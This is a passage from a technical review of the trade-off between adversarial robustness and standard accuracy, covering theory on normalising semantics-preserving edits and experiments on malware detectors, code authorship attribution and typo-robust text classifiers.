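| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) |

Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinarily trained matches, each by about 0.4 points. Ninety-four of the 184 matches are proxies with a different design, used because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For example, a robust 70-layer network on CIFAR-10 is compared with a 40-layer network half as wide. The larger network would probably do better than the smaller one after ordinary training, so this comparison may understate the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the loss is smaller when only exact matches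 are counted, but that figure is based on ten models, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of robust training. The reference figures come from different laboratories and training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 (at 8/255) and CIFAR-100 used extra training data. Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary model of any design, which gives mean losses of 7.7 to 29.5 points. Those larger figures combine the accuracy lost to robustness with the advantages of better networks and more data.

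The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the averages include many methods that later work has overtaken. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue at the same limit of 8/255, from 2024, has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, under a stronger set of attacks. The images and the allowed changes are the same, so the part of the accuracy loss that has since disappeared can't have been an unavoidable result of the data. The best ordinary model is still 5.9 points more accurate, and nobody has shown how much of that difference a better robust model could recover.

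## Robustness against accuracy under semantics-preserving edits

Under semantics-preserving edits, the accuracy a robust classifier must give up depends on which inputs the edits connect and which labels those inputs usually have, not on the distance between inputs. For small numerical perturbations, the dispute over accuracy was largely about how close together inputs with different labels lie. Wang and colleagues concentrate on the accuracy that any robust classifier must lose because of the data, since an exact normaliser already makes any classifier robust to the edits it undoes.

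### Three patterns of edits

A classifier can be robust to an edit that turns x into z without losing accuracy if both inputs have the same most likely label. For example, a malware detector loses no accuracy by ignoring the difference between for-loops and while-loops if malware authors use each as often as other programmers do.

Robustness lowers accuracy when an adversary can swap two inputs that usually have different labels. Suppose that x makes up 30% of inputs and is always malicious, while z makes up 20% and is always harmless. The adversary can turn either into the other, and the remaining half of the inputs don't affect the comparison. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels x and z correctly, which adds 50 percentage points to its standard accuracy but nothing to its robust accuracy. A classifier that labels both malicious gets 30 points on each measure.

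The edits here don't change what a program does. When a malware author turns x into z, the program stays malicious but gets a feature vector that only harmless programs had before. The two library calls in the running example work the same way, except that each appears in both kinds of program.

If every edit is reversible, there is an exact formula for the loss. A classifier gets robust accuracy from an equivalence group E only if it gives all the members one label. The best choice is the group's most common label. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of drawing input x with label y, the gap between the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy is

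$$\sum_{E}\Big[\sum_{x\in E}\max_y P(x,y)\;-\;\max_y\sum_{x\in E}P(x,y)\Big].$$

In the running example, 40% of programs are malicious and use call A, 10% are harmless and use A, 10% are malicious and use B, and 40% are harmless and use B. The first term is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the second is 0.5, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding bound for neural networks with a built-in symmetry. They define a group's "total dissent" as the share of the group that doesn't have its majority label, and show that an invariant classifier's error is at least the sum of these shares. In their smallest example, the symmetry swaps two inputs with different labels and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, so every invariant classifier is wrong at least 30% of the time. *On Uncertainty Calibration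 for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same bound.

The paper also considers handwritten digits turned upside down. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that never occurs in the data. Only the 6s and 9s add to the bound. The upside-down 4 adds nothing because it is absent from the data, but the paper shows that building in this kind of symmetry can still do harm.

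When edits are one-way, robustness can conflict even with robust accuracy. Suppose x makes up 20% of inputs and is malicious. The adversary can turn it into z₁, which makes up 30% of inputs and is malicious, or into z₂, which makes up 30% and is harmless. Neither z₁ nor z₂ can become anything else. Because x can become either one, a classifier that is robust everywhere must give all three inputs the same label.

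| Label for x | Label for z₁ | Label for z₂ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | 50% | 50% |
| Malicious | Malicious | Harmless | 80% | 60% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 30% | 30% |

The classifier in the middle row fails at x because the adversary can turn x into z₂, which the classifier labels harmless. It labels z₁ and z₂ correctly, and the adversary can't change either of them. Requiring robustness at every input would protect the 20% of inputs at x but mislabel the 30% at z₂. If x made up more than 30% of inputs, protecting it would give the higher robust accuracy.

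### Merging interchangeable inputs

A normaliser replaces each input with one chosen member of its equivalence group. This lowers standard accuracy when inputs in the same group usually have different labels, but Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that it doesn't lower the best achievable robust accuracy. Some classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy gives all inputs in a group the same label, so a classifier that receives only the chosen members can reproduce its predictions.

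They prove this by relabelling one input at a time. If a classifier gives different labels to x and z, two inputs in the same group, they change its label for z to match its label for x. An adversary who can reach either input can reach both, so the original classifier already failed at every input from which the adversary can reach them. The change makes no difference to robust accuracy at all other inputs, so the new classifier's robust accuracy is at least as high.

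A more direct proof covers all the groups at once. Putting the normaliser N in front of any classifier f gives a new system that labels x as f(N(x)).

1. Suppose f is correct and robust at x. Then it gives the correct label, y, to everything in the reachable set of x.
2. Let z be any input the adversary can reach from x. Since z and N(z) are in the same group, the adversary can also turn z into N(z).
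3. So N(z) is in the reachable set of x too, and f(N(z)) = y.

The new system is correct and robust at every input where f was, because the normaliser only makes edits that the adversary could have made, and f was already robust to those.

In the example with shares of 30% and 20%, merging x and z lowers the best standard accuracy from 50 points to 30 and leaves the best robust accuracy at 30 points.

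### How far the theorem reaches

Wang and colleagues state the theorem for the class of all labelling functions. Their proof relies on this, because relabelling one input can take a classifier out of a smaller class, such as linear classifiers. The direct proof applies the same f to the normal forms without relabelling any input, so normalizing inputs can't lower the best robust accuracy for any class of classifiers, and may raise it. In the earlier five-bit example, no linear classifier could label all the raw inputs correctly, but one could after the two equivalent bits became a single bit.

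A more practical limitation is that the theorem is about the best possible classifier, which training may not find. When exact normalisation makes standard and robust accuracy equal, ordinary training on normal forms at least has robust accuracy as its objective.

The equivalence groups also don't have to be exact, as long as the only errors are failures to merge interchangeable programs. A normaliser with such errors no longer guarantees robustness, but it still can't lower the best achievable robust accuracy, because the adversary can turn each program into its normal form.

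Merging too much is worse. If the adversary in the example couldn't exchange x and z, the best robust accuracy would be 50 points, but a normaliser that merged them anyway would reduce it to 30. An overly broad list of equivalent library calls could cause this kind of loss in a malware detector.

When edits are one-way, the proof requires that the adversary can turn every input into its normal form. The source-code normaliser meets this condition when it changes "float" to "double", even if no edit on the list changes it back. A normaliser that sends x, z₁ and z₂ to the same form fails the condition, because the adversary can't turn z₁ into z₂ or z₂ into z₁. Merging these three inputs would lower the best robust accuracy from 60% to 50%.

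The adversary must also be able to make any number of edits, because the proof adds the edits from z to N(z) to a chain that may already be long. Suppose that four versions of a program form a row, with one reversible edit between neighbours. Ann writes the first two, which make up 40% and 10% of submissions, and Ben writes the last two, which make up 10% and 40%. If the adversary can make only one edit, a classifier that labels all four correctly is robust at both ends of the row, so its robust accuracy is 80%. Merging all four gives them the same label, which reduces robust accuracy to 50%. Merging can therefore reduce robust accuracy when the adversary can make only a few edits.

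### Normalising some edits and training against the rest

Wang and colleagues' combined framework normalises the reversible edits and uses adversarial training against the others. The trade-off analysis explains this division. For interchangeable inputs, at least one best classifier ignores the differences, so the normaliser can remove them in advance. For one-way edits, the best classifier may have to leave some inputs unprotected, and which ones depends on how common the inputs are. Unlike a fixed rule for merging inputs, adversarial training can take these frequencies into account.

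Suppose that half of the programs at x use call A and half use call B, and that the adversary can swap the calls. The normaliser merges the two versions. Adversarial training then compares the remaining choices by their errors under attack. Labelling everything malicious misclassifies z₂, which is 30% of inputs, while labelling z₂ harmless misclassifies x, which is 20%. Training should therefore lead to a classifier that labels z₂ harmless.

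During training, the attack starts from the normal form N(x) instead of x. This doesn't weaken it, because members of an equivalence group have the same reachable set. However, the attack may produce a program that isn't in normal form, for example by inserting code with a for-loop. The deployed system would normalise that program before classifying it. The malware detector avoids this mismatch between training and deployment because its training attack only switches merged features on, which always gives another vector of merged features.

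Merging interchangeable features is an older idea. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik point out that a script can copy a file on Unix with either "cp" or "cat", so a detector of malicious scripts that treats the two as unrelated is easy to evade. They replace each set of interchangeable features with a single feature, such as whether an email contains any word from the set.

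They also found that merging features is safer than dropping them. Developers often keep only the most informative features so that a model doesn't fit accidental patterns in the training data. A spam filter might keep "money" and drop "cash" because spammers rarely used it, and spammers could then switch to "cash", which the filter would ignore. In tests of four kinds of classifier, achieving the lowest error tended to require more features when spammers tried to evade the filter. Merging often beat more elaborate game-based defences on the Enron email collection. It did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection, where an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error rate.

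### When invariance costs nothing

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove that robustness to some edits needn't lower standard accuracy. They study rotations and shifts of images. Their theorem assumes that each image belongs to exactly one set of interchangeable versions, and that the class of classifiers includes every classifier that gives the same output for all images in a set. It also assumes unlimited data and, most importantly, that all images in a set have the same label probabilities.

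The proof works within one set at a time. Because the label probabilities are the same for every image in the set, the output that gives the lowest average loss on one image also gives the lowest on the others. A classifier can therefore use that output for the whole set and still have the lowest possible standard loss. An adversary can't change this classifier's output, so its robust loss equals its standard loss. Since no classifier's robust loss is below its standard loss, this one has the lowest possible value of both. Any other classifier with the lowest robust loss must then have the lowest standard loss too.

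The result doesn't apply to norm-bounded perturbations, because the regions around different images overlap, so they don't divide the images into separate sets. It also doesn't contradict the loss of 30 points in the example with calls A and B. Swapping those calls is reversible and never changes whether a program is malicious, but 80% of the programs with call A are malicious, compared with 20% of those with call B, so the label probabilities differ within the group.

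The experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and the SVHN house numbers. For each test image, the attack tried 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels, and used the most damaging one.

| Images | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| SVHN | Adversarial, with a penalty for changed outputs | 96.1% | 92.7% |
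| SVHN | Adversarial, on original and altered images | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with a penalty for changed outputs | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on original and altered images | 93.4% | 68.1% |

House numbers appear at various angles in the original photographs, so Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml expected robust training to help classify them. On CIFAR-10, the more robust of the two networks lost 1.7 points of standard accuracy. Small rotations don't change what the photographs show, so this loss probably comes from limited data or imperfect training. The network trained on both original and altered images gained 1.3 points, which also suggests that a loss isn't inherent in the data.

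The attack doesn't quite match the theorem, because it allows rotations of up to 30° from an image's starting angle. An image already tilted 20° can end up at 50°, so the sets of versions overlap. The 2019 networks are also small by later standards, and their accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

### Was the lost accuracy worth having?

A classifier that has to ignore a predictive feature loses standard accuracy, but that accuracy may not have lasted anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that a detector that relies on call A gives "a false sense of security", since its accuracy depends on attackers having no reason to change, and deploying the detector gives them a reason.

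Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this loss of accuracy in a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, and used models to predict characteristics such as income from these records. They offered some participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as high earners, and varied how much participants knew about the model. Making more phone calls doesn't raise a person's income, so such changes in phone use resemble semantics-preserving edits. Telling participants how the model worked reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. The reduction was about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake.

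Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, make a theoretical case for dropping such features. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment directly, while education predicts it only because both depend on a hidden factor, such as social background. They split the loss after applicants adapt into three parts:

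- the loss from not knowing the hidden factor
- a transfer error, which arises because the old relationship between features and outcomes no longer holds
- the randomness that remains in the outcome

A classifier that uses only causes such as income has no transfer error if it was optimal before people adapted. Ignoring education loses some information, but this loss can't exceed the uncertainty about the hidden factor. No such limit exists for a classifier that uses every feature.

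"No limit" refers here to cross-entropy, a loss that grows indefinitely as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The error rate can't exceed 100%, so the danger is smaller for a detector that only has to choose a label. Loans also differ from malware because applicants who raise their income become more likely to repay, while changing a malicious program's library calls doesn't make it any safer.

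Counting the lost accuracy as real makes more sense when most inputs are not adversarial. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that in malware detection, only malware authors would change features to evade a detector. Many may not bother. In the running example, 80 of the 100 malware authors use call A. If 60 of those 80 switch to call B, a detector that flags call A classifies 100 of the 200 programs correctly, the same number as a detector that ignores the calls. If fewer than 60 switch, the feature is still worth using.

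The same calculation applies to a whole defence. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on unaltered inputs and raises it by 50 on attacked ones, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues measured for authorship attribution. The defence then reduces total errors only if more than one input in six is attacked. If only 10 inputs in 1,000 are attacked, it causes 99 additional errors on the unaltered inputs and prevents five on the attacked ones. It could still be worthwhile if an error on an attacked input did about 20 times as much harm as an error on an unaltered one. That is plausible for malware detection, but less so for plagiarism detection, where an error on an unaltered input can mean that a student is wrongly suspected of copying code. Wang and colleagues call the trade-off worthwhile only "when a sizable portion of the inputs come from adversarial sources".

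However, the share of adversarial inputs can change. Attackers have little reason to avoid call A until a detector penalises it, so a low rate of evasion in old data is weak evidence that a feature will remain useful. Evasion rates may also differ between features, because some are much harder to change than others.

Dropping every feature an attacker can change isn't a realistic alternative. Gimenez and colleagues argue that hardly any would be left, because almost every feature a detector can extract without running a program is at least partly changeable. They add that the changes vary in difficulty. Free tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, but removing certain library calls requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its author may not have. Björkegren and colleagues similarly object that models that exclude some behaviours and trust the rest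 in effect assume that the excluded behaviours take no effort to fake and the others are impossible to fake. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) instead chooses features based on both accuracy without an attack and how hard the resulting classifier is to evade.

Another compromise is to keep a feature but rely on it less. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study settings where data become less informative as decisions depend on them more. They conclude that a decision-maker should commit to underusing such data.

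The running example can illustrate this. Suppose that the detector flags a program with call A only with probability w, and never flags one with call B. Malware authors differ in how much trouble it is to switch. Some would do so to avoid even a small risk of being flagged, others only to avoid a large one, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share w of the 80 authors who use A then switches to B. The number of correct answers among the 200 programs is

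$$\underbrace{80\,w(1-w)}_{\text{malware caught}}+\underbrace{20(1-w)}_{\text{harmless, call A}}+\underbrace{80}_{\text{harmless, call B}}.$$

Always flagging call A (w = 1) gives 40% accuracy, and ignoring it (w = 0) gives 50%. The best value, w = 0.375, gives about 56%.

At that value, 30 of the 80 authors have switched, and 50 of the 70 programs that still use call A are malicious. A developer who retrained the detector on this data would have reason to flag every program that uses call A, because doing so would seem to raise accuracy to 65%. Accuracy would fall to 40% once the other 50 authors switched too. The compromise therefore works only if the developer relies on call A less than the current data seem to justify.

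## What defended classifiers lose and gain in experiments

Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy normalising loses on unaltered inputs and gains on attacked ones, in authorship attribution and malware detection. Other researchers have made the same measurements for monotone detectors, misspelt text and, since 2025, Android and Windows malware.

### Authorship attribution

The authorship data are the 204 programmers' solutions to eight contest problems, 1,632 C++ files. Wang and colleagues trained on solutions to seven problems, tested on solutions to the eighth, and averaged the results over all eight choices of test problem. The attack, by Quiring and colleagues, searches through sequences of edits, using the classifier's scores to guide the search. In the results below, the attacker knew about the normaliser and scored each edited program after normalising it.

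| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Under attack, 35 kinds of edit that the normaliser covers | Under attack, all 42 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, undefended | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Neural network, adversarially trained | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Neural network, normalised | 78.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| Decision trees, undefended | 90.4% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| Decision trees, normalised | 76.1% | 70.5% | 37.3% |

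Normalising lowered the neural network's standard accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and raised its accuracy under attack by 50.1 points. It therefore reduces total errors only if adversaries send more than 9.7/(9.7 + 50.1), or about 16%, of the inputs. The decision trees lost 14.3 points of standard accuracy, and for them adversaries must send more than 20% of the inputs before normalising reduces total errors.

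These shares depend on which edits the attacker can make. With all 42 kinds, the neural network's share rises only slightly, from 16.2% to 16.5%, because the undefended network also loses almost all its accuracy. The decision trees' share rises from 20% to 28%.

Adversarial training did much worse. It lowered accuracy on unedited programs by 11.7 points and raised accuracy against the 35 kinds of edit by 9.7, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of all inputs came from adversaries. The trained network classified about 60% of programs correctly under the weakened attack that Wang and colleagues had used to train it, but only 30.8% under the full attack.

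The normaliser's protection depended little on secrecy. An attacker who knew nothing about the normaliser reduced the network's accuracy to 73.7%, while one who knew about it reduced accuracy to 71.2%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on unaltered programs to the unavoidable trade-off. Some of the loss surely is unavoidable, because a programmer's preference for for-loops is evidence of authorship and the normaliser erases it. But they trained the network for normalised code with the same design and settings as the original one, and nobody has tested whether settings chosen for normalised code would recover part of the 9.7 points lost.

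### Merging equivalent library calls

For malware, Wang and colleagues took 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs from an existing collection and used a fifth for testing. Their combined defence merges equivalent library calls, then uses adversarial training against added calls. They ran three attack algorithms on each malicious program and counted it as missed if any attack succeeded.

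| Detector | Missed malware, unaltered | Missed malware, attacked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially trained against added calls | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarially trained against added and swapped calls | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Combined defence | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The detector in the second row comes from earlier work by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who considered only attacks that add calls. It missed nine in ten malicious programs once the attacker could also swap calls. The detector in the third row was trained against swaps but still missed 27.9%, mostly because of one attack that was too slow to include in its training. That attack searches for the most damaging calls within each group and then combines them. The combined defence removes the choice of calls within a group, so this attack has no options to search.

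On this test set, half malicious and half harmless, the combined defence lowers standard accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point. It raises more false alarms but misses less unaltered malware. The trade-off is worse where malware is rare. Among 1,000 programs of which ten are malicious, the undefended detector would raise 99 false alarms and the combined one about 118. Even if all ten malicious programs were altered to evade detection, the combined detector would catch only about nine more of them. It would be worth using only if a missed piece of malware did at least about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

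That condition is easy to meet in most settings, but neither detector is close to usable as an antivirus product, because their false-alarm rates are about ten times the 1% target common in other malware studies.

### The price of monotone detectors

A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature is added, so an attacker who can only add features cannot turn a detection into a miss. Incer and colleagues compared a monotone detector with an ordinary one on more than a million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained the detectors on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware and the monotone one caught 61.9%.

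Incer and colleagues didn't attack either detector. The monotone detector's robustness follows from its design, and Zhong and colleagues had already shown that changing five features on average was enough to evade an undefended classifier. The 12.7-point loss has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The monotone detector must ignore evidence that a program is harmless, and it had only about half of the 200,000 features because Incer and colleagues had dropped the unsafe ones.

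A partial guarantee reduced accuracy much less. In one test, a system flagged a program if either an ordinary detector or a monotone one flagged it. The system caught 73% of the malware, about as much as the ordinary detector alone, with 1.1% false alarms. The guarantee covered the 56% that the monotone detector caught by itself.

Gimenez and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the features from that of monotonicity. They ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. Robustness is the share of these programs that none of the attacks got past the detector. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious program higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. All the detectors in this table are collections of decision trees of the same type.

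| Features | Monotone? | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, a standard set of several thousand | No | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Yes | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER features that no example attack had lowered | No | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER features that no example attack had lowered | Yes | 86.7% | 100% |
| 40 features chosen by hand as hard to change | No | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 features chosen by hand as hard to change | Yes | 76.2% | 100% |

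On the full EMBER feature set, monotonicity lowered the AUC by almost five points without adding any robustness, because the attacks could lower some of the features. Nearly all the robustness came from choosing suitable features. With 40 features chosen by hand, ordinary trees withstood 99% of the tests. Making them monotone raised this to 100% but lowered the AUC by 16 points.

The two robustness figures mean different things, so comparing them directly can understate the monotone detector's benefit. Its 100% holds against every attacker who can only raise these features. The ordinary trees withstood eight attacks that each had one minute and didn't use the trees' internal structure. An attacker with more time and knowledge could look for features whose addition lowers the score.

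In the same experiments, Gimenez and colleagues gave each defence 1,033 edited programs to learn from. Adversarial training on these programs left detection as good as before, with an AUC of 97.6%, and about 95% of the attacks then failed. However, the training examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

On Android, the most recent monotone detector, MalSets, seems to do much better than its predecessors. Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained it and twelve earlier detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the 30 months up to December 2024. They tested five attacks that inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one, and none got any malware past MalSets. In a test where the attacked apps also entered the monthly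 updates, MalSets had the highest F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. Herzog and colleagues still expect it to fail on malware that differs from harmless apps only by lacking something they contain.

### Misspelt words

Merging also measurably reduces accuracy on text. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary who can put one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million such versions. Like a normaliser, their defence sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups and replaces each word, or misspelt word, with the most common member of its group. The language model BERT then classifies the result.

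They averaged the results over six standard tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

| System | Unaltered text | Search attack | Every allowed combination of typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computed |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| Groups that join all words sharing a typo | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
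| Smaller groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column gives true robust accuracy, which researchers can rarely compute. Jones and colleagues could compute it here because most sentences, with all their misspelt versions, reduce to a handful of encoded sentences, and they could run BERT on each one. The undefended model's true robust accuracy is at most 6.6%, because a limited search for misspellings already lowered its accuracy to that level. The smaller groups therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.1 points and raised robust accuracy by at least 64.7, so the break-even share is at most 13.5%.

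The smaller groups did better both on unaltered text and under attack. To protect every word, the larger groups have to join any two words that share a possible typo, then any word that shares a typo with either of those, and so on. This puts "at" and "about" together, although they share no typo, because each shares one with the rare word "abet". The adversary can make only one typo per word, so most of this merging adds no protection. The smaller groups leave "abet" unprotected and keep "at" and "about" apart. Merging the row of four programs by Ann and Ben lowered robust accuracy for the same reason.

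The loss in standard accuracy was 3.9 points for recognising paraphrases and 15.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also depended on the edits. When the adversary could instead rearrange the inner letters of each word in any way, the undefended model's accuracy fell to 15.7%, but the defended model had a robust accuracy of 81.4%. Its standard accuracy can't be lower than that, so this defence lowered standard accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Rearranging letters rarely turns one common word into another, so the groups can stay small.

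### The 2025 Android competition

The studies so far used different data, attacks and false-alarm rates, so their results are hard to compare. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning, to test Android malware detectors under the same rules. Its three tracks covered attacks on feature vectors, attacks that edit the apps themselves, and the natural change of apps over time.

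*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the detector that won the feature-vector track. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Only detectors that wrongly flagged at most 1% of the harmless apps could enter the two attack tracks. Attackers could change up to 100 of an app's features, out of about 1.46 million, and used the detector's scores to guide their choice of changes.

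The table shows the share of malware that four of the detectors caught. DREBIN is a simple linear detector from 2014. SecSVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights evenly, so that no single feature matters much. C-PCT is a neural network designed for regular updates.

| Detector | False alarms | Unaltered malware caught | Caught after 25 feature changes | Caught after 100 feature changes | Caught after edits to the app |
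|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust wasn't an official entry in the track with edited apps, so its 77.7% there comes from its developers' own evaluation.

DeepTrust gained robustness and also caught the most unaltered malware, but it raised more false alarms. On the test apps, it caught 13 more malicious apps than DREBIN but wrongly flagged 49 harmless ones, compared with DREBIN's 18. Every detector catches more malware if its developer allows more false alarms, so a fair comparison would set both to the same false-alarm rate. Still, the difference in false alarms is far too small to explain the gap between their detection rates under attack.

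DeepTrust combines two neural networks, adversarially trained in different ways, with a detector of unusual apps. The more robust network judges each app first, and if it is confident enough that the app is malicious, its verdict is final. Otherwise the other network and the detector check the app, and if they find nothing suspicious, the first network decides. By itself, the more robust network wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless apps, which exceeded the competition's limit, and caught 12.4% of malware after 100 changes. The full system met the limit and caught 19.9%.

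Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's difficulty in telling which network produced a score. An edit that lowers one network's score may not affect the other's, so the scores no longer guide the search reliably. This hinders an attacker who sees only scores, but it is weaker protection than a normaliser provides. An attacker who knew the sequence could look for changes that fool both networks at once, and the competition didn't include such an attacker.

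In the track on change over time, where nobody attacked the detectors, DREBIN, the simplest detector, came first with a score of 0.793. DeepTrust came second with 0.782, so its defence against attacks did little harm to performance on newer apps.

### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Retraining on recent malware complicates adversarial training, because a developer has many old examples to attack but few new ones. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied this problem with AdvDA, a detector that converts Windows programs into images. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled programs from the current month, then tested it on malware from the following month. They repeated this for five months.

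The experiments used two attacks. One changes each pixel of the image by up to 8/255 of its range, whether or not a working program could produce the resulting image. The other, MalGuise, edits the program itself. It reroutes function calls through an added section of code that contains some instructions with no effect and then returns to the original path. The table shows averages over the five months and three false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%.

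| Adversarial training | Pixel attacks that succeed | Program edits that succeed | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Changed pixels, old and new programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Edited new malware, unaltered old malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Edited new and old malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on edited versions of the new malware more than halved the success rate of program edits and had almost no drawbacks. Editing the old malware as well lowered the success rate by only another 1.9 points, less than it varied from month to month. It also cut the detector's ability to catch unaltered malware by more than half and made each update take 77 times as long as without a defence, with nearly all of that time spent editing the old programs.

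Li and colleagues suggest that edits to old malware are too specific to each program to help the detector much with new malware. The training design may matter just as much. The edited programs replaced the originals in the training data, so a detector trained on edited old and new malware had hardly any unedited malware to learn from. None of the defences they tried kept both the original and the edited version of each program. Training image classifiers on both original and rotated images, as a defence against rotations, had raised standard accuracy, so training on real edits may not always cause such a severe loss.

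The reported success rates probably understate how often the attacks would succeed with typical malware. To compare the defences fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors had caught, which left the clearest cases, sometimes fewer than 100 a month. The undefended detector was also unusually hard to fool with program edits. The same attack evaded another detector, which reads a program's bytes directly, more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, is insensitive to small local changes.

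### Why tests on vectors and programs disagree

The same detector can look fragile when an attacker changes feature vectors directly and robust when the attacker has to edit a program. DeepTrust caught 19.9% of malware in the first kind of test and 77.7% in the second. One reason is that the feature vectors an attacker finds may not belong to any working app. Another is that editing apps makes the search harder. The competition's software tried each edit on a copy of the app, discarded those that broke it, and then had to build a new app for every combination it scored. A low success rate may therefore mean that few edits that evade detection exist, or only that the search was too slow to find them. More computing time would help an attacker only in the second case.

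The two tests can also rank detectors differently. After 100 changes to the feature vector, SecSVM caught 5.4% of the malware and C-PCT caught almost none. When the attacker edited the apps themselves, C-PCT caught three times as much malware as SecSVM.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, robustness to pixel changes did not carry over to program edits, or the reverse. Training malware detectors against pixel changes cut the success rate of pixel attacks from 100% to 12.1%, but it also lowered detection of unaltered malware by 12.8 percentage points. The success rate of program edits fell only from 12.9% to 10.2%, well within the variation between months. The detectors that best withstood program edits failed against every pixel attack.

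Pierazzi and colleagues' theorem linking the two kinds of attack doesn't apply here, because the pixel attack doesn't allow every change that real edits can cause. The pixel attack makes tiny changes everywhere, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places, so resisting one doesn't show that a classifier can resist the other.

Herzog and colleagues used a method that lies between the two. They started from 33,280 pieces of code that earlier researchers had cut out of harmless apps, with a record of every feature each piece adds, including side effects. Their attacks combined these recorded features without building the apps. Each step then corresponds to code an attacker could insert, and the search is fast enough to try many combinations. However, an app with up to 100 such insertions might no longer work.

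Wang and colleagues tested malware detection on vectors alone, because their collection contains lists of library calls but not the programs. Their attacks could add any call or swap equivalent ones, even in combinations that no working program would use, so the test was stricter than reality in that respect. But the attacks couldn't remove a call without replacing it with an equivalent one. A malware author may be able to remove calls by using a packer to hide a program's contents, and the figure of 5.5% missed malware doesn't cover this case.

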